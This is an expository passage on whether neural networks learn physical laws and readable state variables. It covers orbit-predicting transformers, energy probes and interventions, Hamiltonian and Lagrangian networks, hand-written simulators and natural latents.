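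Some learned rules hold well beyond their training examples, though only tests can show how far. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video models to show how an object hanging from a ceiling moves when an earthquake shakes the building. The training rewarded only accurate video, with no term for physics. One model, Wan, stayed accurate for new shaking patterns, objects and scenes.

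The variables θ and ω have known meanings before anyone writes down the law, because θ can be measured with a protractor and ω with a protractor and a clock, but nobody assigns meanings to the 200 numbers in a network's middle layer.

### What training can change

A neural network can predict something physically impossible even though the chip it runs on always obeys physics. For example, it might predict that a pendulum will swing higher and higher without a push, which would require energy from nowhere. The transistors computing that prediction still follow the laws of electricity, just as ink follows the laws of chemistry when it spells out a false sentence.

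It would therefore be wrong to contrast physical systems with learned ones, and some systems are clearly both. The review *Beyond Silicon* (2026) defines physical neural networks as systems that use the natural dynamics of a material to train and compute, instead of relying only on arithmetic in a digital processor. Stern, Frim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive learning in tunable dynamical systems*, describe such systems by the equation

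dx/dt = F(x, w, t).

Here x lists the physical quantities that change while the system responds to an input, such as voltages. The list w contains the quantities that training adjusts between responses, such as how well each connection conducts electricity. These stay fixed during a response.

Suppose two adjustable resistors in series connect a 10-volt source to ground. If their conductances are w₁ and w₂, the voltage at the point between them is 10w₁/(w₁ + w₂). To get an output of 3 volts, training could set w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 7. Ohm's law holds whatever the conductances are, but training explains why this circuit gives 3 volts and not 5. If one resistor later wears out, the circuit will give the wrong voltage, but Ohm's law will still hold. Training therefore sets the parameters and physics sets everything else, though both can occur in the same equation.

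Physics also limits how such a system can train itself. Stern and colleagues show that, when a system's dynamics would look different in reverse, exact gradient descent requires someone to calculate and apply a correction at every node and every moment, which is impractical for a large network. They instead let errors spread forwards in time from the outputs. This method only approximates the gradient, but they used it to train simulated oscillators, neurons and chemical reactions.

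### Good orbits, bad forces

In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This law also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues, whose Othello experiments came up earlier, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the law that explains them.

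Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, either a week or six months apart. Each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999. This is much better than guessing that the planets stay still, although a high R² is easy to get over short intervals. That guess scores about 0.985 for the Earth over a week. The model could also generate long, accurate orbits.

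Vafa and colleagues used their inductive bias probe to find out what the model had learned. A few examples never determine how to extrapolate to new cases, so the way a model extrapolates reveals its inductive bias. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which make up the Newtonian state.

The researchers made 100 small datasets, each of which labelled orbits with a different linear function of this state. They trained a copy of the transformer a little further on each dataset and asked it to label new orbits. For any two orbits xᵢ and xⱼ, they then measured how similar the answers were:

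I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²],

where m_D(x) is the answer for orbit x after training on dataset D, and E is the average over the datasets. A score of zero means the two answers always agree. Finally, the researchers compared these scores with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

Suppose the state is a single number s and each dataset labels orbits with a times s, where a is drawn at random and a² averages 1. The oracle's answers for s = 1 and s = 1.1 differ by 0.1a, so the score is −0.01. For s = 1 and s = 3, it is −4. If the transformer scored −2 on both pairs, it would not be extrapolating from s. The real transformer failed in this way, often giving different answers for orbits with very similar states and similar answers for orbits with very different ones.

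Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and summarised its answers using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They got a different formula from each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers every time.

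Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the strange formulas are better evidence that no simple law fits the model's answers than that the model learned five odd laws. Part of the test may also be unfair, because the model needs the planet's mass to get the size of the force right but sees only positions, from which it can learn very little about that mass. A planet's acceleration is Gm₂/r², where m₂ is the mass of the sun, so a planet twice as heavy would follow almost the same path.

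The direction of the force doesn't have this problem, because the force always points from the planet to the sun. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers and gave each 25 examples of forces per orbit. They scored directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random directions. The ordinary model scored only 0.337 on average, so the unfairness about mass can't explain the whole failure.

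The scores also depend on the network's architecture. Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to networks that had learned to follow a walker on a line with five positions. On the two scales used for Othello, an LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.782 for sequences that left the walker in the same place and 0.921 for those that left it in different places. A transformer trained on the same data scored 0.483 and 0.677.

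### From Kepler towards Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that would lead a transformer to learn Newton's law. They began with the 7,000 tokens, each of which starts training with a random list of numbers, so tokens 3,500 and 3,501 are at first as unrelated as tokens 1 and 7,000. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token's list with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents coordinates this imprecisely will have trouble computing distances, and therefore forces.

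Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers. Small errors then grew quickly when the model used its own predictions as input, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to cope with such errors. It then predicted better than the best models with tokens.

With a memory of 100 positions, the improved model resembled Kepler more than Newton. Probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues then cut the memory to two positions. This is enough for Newton's law because, for a short time step Δ,

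r(t+Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) − Δ²GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. With this short memory, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and that for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

The experiment shows that changing a network's architecture can change which quantities it represents most clearly. It is weaker evidence that the network uses forces in its calculations, because it relies on probes rather than interventions. The sun's mass was also the same for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which the model received as input. Models with longer memories made smaller errors over long predictions than the Newtonian model, apparently because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Liu and colleagues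 speculate that the Newtonian model would do better on motion very unlike the training data.

Christou and colleagues changed the objective instead. They also trained their transformer to output each planet's angular momentum, which is proportional to xv_y − yv_x and stays constant along an orbit. The part of the network that produced this output wasn't used to generate orbits, but the average squared error of 128-step predictions still fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). In a later comparison, this model did better than the ordinary one in all five training runs, but in only three of the five did it do better than a model trained to output a quantity that isn't conserved. It is therefore unclear how much the conservation itself helped.

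More accurate orbits didn't always conserve angular momentum better. When a model was also trained to predict how its own representation of a planet would change, the position error fell from 0.203 to 0.140, but the drift in angular momentum rose from 0.454 to 0.727. Real planets can't show this trade-off, because the law that determines their positions also keeps their angular momentum constant.

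### Energy that a network doesn't need

Energy is a good test of whether a network uses a conserved quantity that it represents. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks to predict the next state of various physical systems from the current one. They used a linear probe to find the direction u, of length 1, that best encoded the energy. Then they performed an interchange along this direction only. If h(s) is the activation for state s and s′ is another state, the edited activation is

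h′ = h(s) + u[u·h(s′) − u·h(s)].

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), h(s) = (1, 0) and h(s′) = (0, 2). The values along u are 0.6 for h(s) and 1.6 for h(s′), so the edit adds 1 × u to h(s) and gives (1.6, 0.8). This activation has the same value along u as h(s′) and the same component perpendicular to u as h(s).

Liao and Cao measured whether the output followed the edit with the correlation

τ = corr(Δg, Δφ),

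where Δg is the change in a chosen output and Δφ is the difference in energy between the two states. A value near 1 means that the output follows the inserted energy, and a value near 0 means that it doesn't. For comparison, they froze the network and trained a small new readout on its activations, which had to report the energy or something that depends on it. For the pendulum, this was the highest angle of the swing.

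| System and conserved quantity | R² of the probe | τ for the next state | τ for the new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Body pulled towards a centre, angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Two bodies in orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Poseidon-B fluid model, kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

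Poseidon-B is a 158-million-parameter fluid model that other researchers had trained. Kinetic energy is only approximately constant in the flows it was tested on. In every row, a probe could read the conserved quantity well, but changing it had almost no systematic effect on the predicted next state.

The pendulum's angle and speed already determine what happens next, so a network that has both doesn't need the energy. Liao and Cao call next-state prediction the worst case for finding a use of energy. The physical law doesn't use energy as an extra input either. Energy stays constant because of how the angle and speed change.

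A correlation near zero can also hide a real effect. Suppose an edit adds energy to a pendulum at its lowest point, and the network correctly predicts a faster swing. The velocity might go from 2 to 2.2 if the pendulum is moving right, and from −2 to −2.2 if it is moving left. The changes of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel out in a correlation with velocity. A better test would check whether the predicted state as a whole has the added energy.

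Liao and Cao's results for momentum show how much the choice of output matters. For two masses joined by a spring, the total momentum is a sum of velocities that the network has to output, so editing it shifts the output directly. They report a τ of −1.02 for this case, but +0.60 for a readout of a curved function of the same momentum. A correlation can't be below −1, so their exact figures call for some caution.

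### Must a readout of energy use the energy?

One could object that the large values in the last column are unsurprising, since the output of a readout trained to report energy should depend on the energy.

For a linear readout, the result follows from algebra. If the readout is w·h + b, where w points along u, the edit changes its output by exactly w·h(s′) − w·h(s), the difference between the two energies that the probe decodes. If the probe is almost perfect, τ has to be close to 1, whatever the network does.

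Liao and Cao's readouts can't all have worked like this, since τ was only 0.31 for the circuit even though the probe's R² was 0.99. A readout can also compute the energy from other parts of the activation, such as those that encode position and speed. The result is therefore not guaranteed, but the objection is still reasonable. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a stricter estimate for the pendulum gave +0.173 instead of +0.97.

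The new readout is best seen as a check on the method, because it shows that the edit can change an output that depends on energy. This makes the near-zero results for the next state more informative. Because the original network stayed frozen and only the readout was new, the result doesn't show that the network would start to use energy under a different objective. The same applies to Poseidon-B.

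Networks trained on different tasks from the start provide better evidence. For a wave on a string of 32 points, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.99 from a network trained to report it, but only 0.13 from one trained to predict the next state. The training objective therefore affected whether the energy could be decoded. The low score also means that the next-state network is not an example of a network that encodes the energy but doesn't use it.

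Liao and Cao argue that their measure can predict which models will fail on new data. They trained 12 models on a separate task that could be solved with a shortcut, and a probe found the relevant quantity in all of them with an R² of 1.00. The six models that relied on the shortcut had an accuracy of 0.14 on new data, while the other six scored 1.00, so the probe score could not predict which models would fail. The difference between the two values of τ, one for the model's own output and one for the new readout, correlated with accuracy on new data at 0.97. This correlation mostly reflects the contrast between the two groups, and it comes from a small artificial task, not from the fluid model.

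### Drift over many steps

Energy can matter over many steps even if it makes no difference to the next one. If a network's predictions add 0.5% to the energy at every step, the error is barely noticeable after one step, but after 50 steps the energy is 28% too high. Training on single steps does little to prevent this, whereas conservation of energy rules it out.

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, studied this drift in DreamerV3, a network that can predict video many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. Bao trained it only on videos of a pendulum, without any labels for energy. A probe would have required such labels, so Bao instead searched for any quantity C that stayed constant within each video but differed between videos. The candidates were sums of products of up to four of the network's internal coordinates, and the search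 looked for a low value of

average variance of C within a video / total variance of C.

In three separately trained models, the search found a quantity that correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. Untrained networks also gave correlations of up to 0.908, so a high correlation alone proves little. The better control was a set of models trained on pendulums with friction, which lose energy. In those models the search found nothing comparable, with correlations of at most 0.09.

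When the trained models ran on their own predictions, C began to drift. Bao corrected the internal state z at each step by

z → z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C/|∇C|²,

where C₀ is the starting value of C, ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest and α is the strength of the correction. For example, let C = z₁² + z₂² and C₀ = 1, and suppose the state has drifted to (1.1, 0). Then C is 1.21 and ∇C is (2.2, 0), and a correction with α = 1 moves the state to about (1.005, 0).

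The strongest correction Bao tried (α = 0.4) reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9% to 3.5%. Holding a random quantity of the same form constant usually made predictions worse, with a median increase in error of 53.9%. In two of the three models, none of the 20 random quantities did better than the learned one. In the third model, three of the random quantities did better, and the best reduced the error by 21.9%, so the benefit wasn't always specific to energy.

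This result is consistent with Liao and Cao's. The network had learned an energy-like quantity that matters for the pendulum's motion, but it hadn't learned to keep that quantity constant, so a correction from outside the network helped. Researchers have designed some networks to conserve energy automatically, but DreamerV3 isn't one of those networks.

### Vortices in a chemical reaction

Other physical quantities do affect what a network predicts. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a large network trained to predict fluids and other physical systems. They computed the difference between its average activations for flows with vortices and for smooth flows. Adding this direction to the network's activations produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed existing ones. Other directions made the fluids mix more or the simulation run faster.

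Changing numbers inside Walrus can make a smooth flow in its simulation form a vortex, but it can't affect a real flow. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus had simulated a realistic disturbance, followed altered but consistent physics, or just made the picture look more like a vortex. A small change was enough when the flow was already close to forming vortices, and the result looked plausible. Flows that were far from forming them needed a large change, which distorted the pressure and velocity.

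Reading a quantity from the activations again proved easier than using it to change the prediction. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes could recover speed, momentum and gravity from the activations of three video generators. The probes recovered gravity much better from the activations than from the models' input, so the models must have computed it from the motion. But the only property of the generated video that the researchers showed they could control was the direction in which a ball rolled.

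When Fear and colleagues added their vortex direction while Walrus was predicting a reaction between two chemicals, small moving spots turned into spirals. In a fluid, vorticity is defined as ∂v_y/∂x − ∂v_x/∂y, where v_x and v_y are the fluid's velocities in the two directions. The simulated chemicals have no velocity, so the direction can't stand for vorticity there. "Rotation" or "spiral pattern" would fit both cases, but people chose those labels by looking at the pictures, and no measurement has shown which, if either, is right.

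## Whether fixing the rules makes a learned state readable

*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* argues that one proposal for making a network's learned variables readable would fail. The proposal is to write the update rule by hand, from known physics, and learn only the state. The reasoning is that if the rule moves simulated atoms the way real atoms move, an atom in the learned state should stand for a real atom.

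### A computer inside the simulator

The post starts with an idealised learner like the one in the diamond example, which searches through all possible programs for those that predict its observations. The proposal replaces the program with a quantum chemistry simulator that people wrote and understand. The search chooses only the simulator's starting state and some "bridging laws", which turn the simulated state at each moment into a predicted observation, such as a webcam picture. The bridging laws never change, and the simulator receives no observations while it runs, so the starting state has to contain everything else needed to predict the observations. The programmers hope to look at the state at any moment and find the diamonds in it.

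Simulating a whole planet atom by atom is far beyond any real computer, and a chemistry simulator leaves out gravity. The post sets these problems aside and objects mainly that the simulator is surely Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting state and enough room.

Billiard balls that follow a law of motion can compute. Suppose the paths of two balls cross. A ball that reaches the crossing alone rolls straight on, but two balls that reach it together bounce off each other onto new paths. A ball therefore appears on a new path only if both balls were present, which is the logical operation AND. With enough balls and walls, one can build any computer circuit this way. A chemistry simulator can also simulate the materials in real computer chips.

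The search could therefore choose a starting state that contains a computer, along with bridging laws that read predictions from the computer's memory. According to the post, this would probably work better than the intended solution, because the simulator has to treat every particle in the same detail, while a program on the simulated computer could use a more accurate theory and skip details that don't matter.

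Programmers who looked at the state would then find the atoms of a computer, and any diamonds they counted would be parts of that computer. The diamonds in the real world would be encoded in the computer's memory, in a format nobody chose.

### How common unintended solutions would be

Some constraint might rule out simulated computers, but the post predicts that the search would still find an unintended solution, because only a small share of starting states and bridging laws use the simulator as intended. The post gives no calculation, and whether the prediction holds depends on how the search weights the different states and laws.

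Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe a starting state, and the search treats all starting states as equally likely. If the intended solution fixes 80 of these facts, the other 20 can vary freely, which leaves 2²⁰ states, or about a million. If a small computer fixes only 30, that leaves 2⁷⁰ states, or about 10²¹, as long as the other matter doesn't disturb the computer. A computer that predicts a webcam is much smaller than a planet with a webcam on it, so this way of counting supports the post.

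A preference for short descriptions also supports it. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a list of their positions needs at least that many numbers. A webcam that produces a million bits per second produces fewer than 10¹¹ bits in a day, so a starting state that just stores the day's recording and plays it back would have a far shorter description than the list, although it would predict nothing about the next day. With more data, a program that predicts the pictures becomes shorter than the recording, but it still doesn't need to list every atom on Earth.

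Both arguments assume that the search considers every possible state. Practical methods usually start from a guess and improve it in small steps. Such a search is unlikely to build a computer, because a partly built computer doesn't improve the predictions. The post's claim is therefore convincing for the idealised search, but much less so for a search that starts near the truth.

Sometimes fixing the rule does work. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, consider a world whose state z changes by a known rule m and appears in pictures x = g(z). They assume that each picture completely determines the state. A learner that reproduces all the pictures while using the rule m may then store a(z) instead of z, but only if

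a(m(z)) = m(a(z)),

so that translating the state and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule first. If the rule doubles z at every step, for example, the learner could store 3z, because 3 × 2z = 2 × 3z. It could not store z + 1, because 2z + 1 is not 2(z + 1). The rule therefore determines where zero is but not the unit of measurement.

Even when the rules are fixed, a learned state can differ from the true one by more than a choice of units. For example, a network could store the angle and speed a pendulum will have one second later. Those values would still obey the pendulum's law, and the network could reproduce the same film, but its designers would mistake the future angle for the current one. Ahuja and colleagues show that a world with several known rules allows fewer such alternatives, because any mapping between the true state and the learned one has to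 fit all the rules.

The simulator doesn't meet these conditions. A webcam shows a tiny part of the world, so countless states produce the same picture. The rule is also only approximately right.

### When the rule is slightly wrong

If the rule is wrong, a wrong state can give better predictions than the right one. Suppose a car starts at 0 metres and drives at 12 metres per second, but the designers' rule sets its speed at 10. The car is at 12 metres after one second and 24 after two. From the true starting point, the rule predicts 10 and 20, for a total squared error of 4 + 16 = 20. The best-fitting starting point is 3 metres, from which the rule predicts 13 and 23, for a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2.

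In a similar example from weather forecasting, Vonich and Hakim (2025) kept the weights of the network GraphCast fixed and adjusted only the starting state, in small steps, to fit the weather that followed (*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*). For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere, so the adjusted states stayed close to the original ones.

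They then used the same starting states in another network, Pangu-Weather. The average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. Part of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in GraphCast's starting states. But some of the changes to the starting states had probably made up for GraphCast's own errors instead of correcting the description of the weather. This is only an analogue of the proposal, because GraphCast's rule is learned, but forecasters who use conventional physical models have long had the same difficulty.

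A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), also allowed small corrections to GraphCast's weights. Forecast error fell by 74% to 80% whether the corrections went mostly into the weights, mostly into the starting state, or into both. A good fit therefore couldn't show whether the state or the rule had been wrong.

The remedy was to accept a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. With this check, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, down from 79% without it, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. Adding the corrections to the weights brought GraphCast's error reduction back up to 75%.

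In the car example, a second model with a speed of 13 metres per second would rule out the false starting point, because that starting point would raise its error from 5 to 41. But a second model with a speed of 11 metres per second would not rule out a false starting point of 1.5 metres, which lowers its own error from 5 to 0.5 and the first model's from 20 to 6.5. Vonich and Hakim likewise warn that errors common to both networks can still go undetected by the referee.

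The bridging laws can also hide errors. *Physics from Video* (2026) points out that programs that learn physics by redrawing video frames can make up for wrong dynamics by adjusting the lighting, texture or viewpoint. One solution is to limit what the drawing step can do. *Physics-as-Inverse-Graphics* (2019) combines known equations of motion with a renderer that moves and places pieces of an image, so that the learned state can be read as positions and velocities. If a renderer can only place a picture of a ball at the coordinates it receives, coordinates that mean anything other than the ball's position are unlikely to reproduce the video.

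### Structure that training cannot remove

Designers can also build a constraint into a network's architecture. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* gives convolutional networks as a successful example. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. If these weights subtract each brightness value from the one to its right, the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 gives 0, 5, 0, 0. When the edge moves one place to the right, so does the 5 in the output. Whatever its weights are, the layer treats an edge the same way everywhere, apart from effects at the image's borders.

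This guarantee doesn't cover what the layer detects. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is in a convolutional network, but the architecture doesn't determine whether the neuron stands for cats and cars or for V shapes.

The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, has memory cells that can hold a value over many steps. Its inventors, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, described an "abuse problem" early in training, when a network can often reduce its error without remembering anything and so may use a memory cell to supply a constant number. Two cells may also end up storing the same information. The architecture makes long memory possible, but what a cell stores, if anything, depends on training.

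Tighter limits can prevent some misuse. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, trained networks in which every simulated body sends a "message", a short list of numbers, to every other body. Each body adds up the messages it receives and uses the total to update its velocity. Forces also add up, so a message could play the role of a force. When messages had as many numbers as a force has components (two on a flat surface), they turned out to be weighted sums of the true force's components. For a force proportional to m/r, where m is the sender's mass and r the distance, a search for a short formula gave one number in the message as

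(0.46mΔy − 1.55mΔx)/r²,

where Δx and Δy are the distances in the two directions. This is a mixture of the two components of the correct force.

Longer messages allowed what Cranmer and colleagues call cheating, in which a message carries a body's own properties, such as its mass and position, and the receiver computes the force. This works for the number of bodies in the training data but can fail with more. In their tests, the error of networks with longer messages rose steeply as the number of bodies grew, while networks with short messages performed better. Even so, the architecture made forces the easiest solution without ruling out a more elaborate code.

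### Building in the conservation of energy

Hamiltonian networks build in part of a physical law. The network receives a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number H. The predicted motion then follows from Hamilton's equations,

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

As the system moves, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0, so it stays constant whatever the weights are, apart from small errors from calculating the motion in time steps.

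*A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) measured how much this helps by comparing a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one of almost the same size, using the same data and the same method for calculating the motion. After a third of a pendulum swing, the Hamiltonian network's squared error was 2.2 times lower than the ordinary network's. After about 16 swings, its squared error was 15.8 times lower and its energy had drifted 42 times less. For orbits, the squared error was 5.5 times lower and the energy drift 8.0 times smaller. The exact ratios for long pendulum predictions are uncertain because the ordinary network's results varied a lot between the five training runs, but its energy error kept growing while the Hamiltonian network's levelled off.

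The quantity a network conserves isn't necessarily the true energy. For a unit mass on a spring, the true energy is ½p² + ½q². Suppose a network learns H = ½p² + 0.45q². If the mass starts at rest at q = 1, H stays at 0.45, but the true energy of the predicted motion falls from 0.5 to 0.45 by the time the mass reaches the centre. In *Benchmarking Energy-Conserving Neural Networks for Learning Dynamics from Data*, Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2020) tested ten networks of this general kind on pendulums and a gyroscope. Each network conserved its own learned energy, but the true energy drifted over time.

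Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) point out in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* that a small error in H can also cause a large error in the motion. Adding 0.01 sin(100q) to H changes it by at most 0.01. But the force depends on the slope of H, which changes by cos(100q), and that can be as large as 1. They reduce the problem by splitting H into kinetic and potential energy and building it from simple local interactions.

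Still, H is easier to read than most learned quantities. If a network predicted the motion perfectly for every q and p, the slopes of H would be right, and H would equal the true energy apart from an added constant. This is possible because the designers supply q and p, so the network doesn't have to learn the state.

Lagrangian networks give a weaker guarantee. They learn a function L of position and velocity, which physicists usually take to be kinetic minus potential energy, and calculate accelerations from it. In *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System*, Rayamajhi and Singal (2026) trained such networks on a mass on a spring. The networks predicted the accelerations correctly, but their L didn't match the usual one. Rayamajhi and Singal conclude that it was apparently another valid L for the same system.

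A system has many valid choices of the Lagrangian L. For the unit mass on a spring, one choice is L = ½v² − ½q², where q is the position and v is the velocity. Adding qv to L doesn't change the predicted motion, because the extra terms cancel in the equation for the acceleration, but it does change the value of L, which goes from 0 to 1 at q = 1 and v = 1. If a network learned this second version, it would predict the motion correctly, but it would be a mistake to read its L as kinetic minus potential energy.

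More structure removes some of this freedom. *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (Lutter and Peters, 2021) uses separate networks for kinetic and potential energy and requires the kinetic energy to depend on the square of the velocity, which rules out a term like qv. Multiplying L by 3 would still give the same free motion but a different response to a known motor force, so data on motor forces can also determine the scale. However, the design assumes a particular kind of mechanical system. Ordinary networks can also learn what happens when bodies collide, which is harder to fit into this framework.

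### What many good models share

Each of these designs requires someone to know the right structure in advance. A comment on *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* suggests leaving the model's structure unconstrained and looking for information that many good models share. If strawberries are a feature of the world and not just of one program, most programs that predict the world well should contain information about them.

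Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this must be so. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
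- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring either of two well-separated portions of the gas gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in the other.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, and Bob's variable explains everything that connects X₁ and X₂, then Bob's variable determines Alice's, because it contains all the information the two parts share, and Alice's variable is part of that information. This guarantee also requires redundancy, meaning that Alice's variable can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, so X₁ must determine Alice's variable.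 The same argument applies to X₂.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's variable is the bias, and Alice's is whether the first batch has more heads or more tails. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

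Often there is no natural latent. Suppose two towns are each wet on half of all days, and their weather matches on 90% of days. The first town's weather meets the mediation condition, but knowing the second town's weather still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first's. Only a constant can be determined with certainty from either town's weather alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the two usually match.

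Natural latents also depend on how one divides up the world. The energies of a million gas molecules give the temperature to within about 0.1%, but an estimate from a single molecule is typically off by about 80%. If X₁ and X₂ were single molecules, temperature would fail the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on at least one suitable division.

This is a partial answer to the simulator problem. Suppose the amount of diamond in a box is a natural latent between two sets of observations, and that the variables in the simulated computer's memory explain how those observations are connected. Then the amount of diamond can be computed from the memory, whatever its format.

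However, the theorem doesn't limit how complicated that computation is. If Bob's variable is just a copy of X₁, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's concept can be computed from the data, which was already clear. As with an overly powerful probe, most of the computation may happen in the translation. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents directly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

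### Do networks converge?

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* reports a small test in which a standard clustering program ran twice on measurements of about 150 iris flowers, with different random starts. The cluster labels from each run carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing the label from one run left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other. The two runs mostly agreed, but they used the same program and the same flowers. The theory also has no good way yet to handle learners whose predictions agree only approximately, as is usual for real networks.

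As broader evidence, Wentworth and Lorell cite the successful merging of separately trained networks and work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), who argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. Some results on belief states and Othello are also consistent with convergence. Recurrent networks and transformers developed essentially the same belief geometry, and seven different language models learned the layout of the Othello board.

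*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* gives several reasons why minds might share concepts. Minds might need concepts that translate well, so that they can communicate or keep using the same concepts as they learn more. The environment might leave few useful options, as when the chaotic motion of a gas wipes out almost all information about it except quantities such as temperature and pressure. Or training might favour the same internal structure in many different systems.

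For today's networks, shared training data is a simpler explanation. Most of them learn from photographs, text and code produced by people, who chose what to photograph and write about. Word counts alone contain a rough map of the world, so two language models could contain the same map because they were trained on similar text. Adding satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also chose what those instruments measure. Similar architectures and training methods could also push networks towards the same solutions.

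This objection matters little to someone who wants to read a language model. They need the model to share human concepts, whether it does so because of how the world is structured or because of the text it learned from. The objection is more serious for networks that learn from data unlike anything people experience, or for the claim that any sufficiently capable system would end up with our concepts. Testing that claim would require networks that learn about the same world from very different data.

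Networks trained on the same data can learn different concepts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on planetary orbits, the ellipse is a better candidate for a natural latent than the force, because any stretch of the orbit is enough to work out the ellipse's size and shape, while the force keeps changing. But only the network with a long memory represented the ellipse more clearly than the force.
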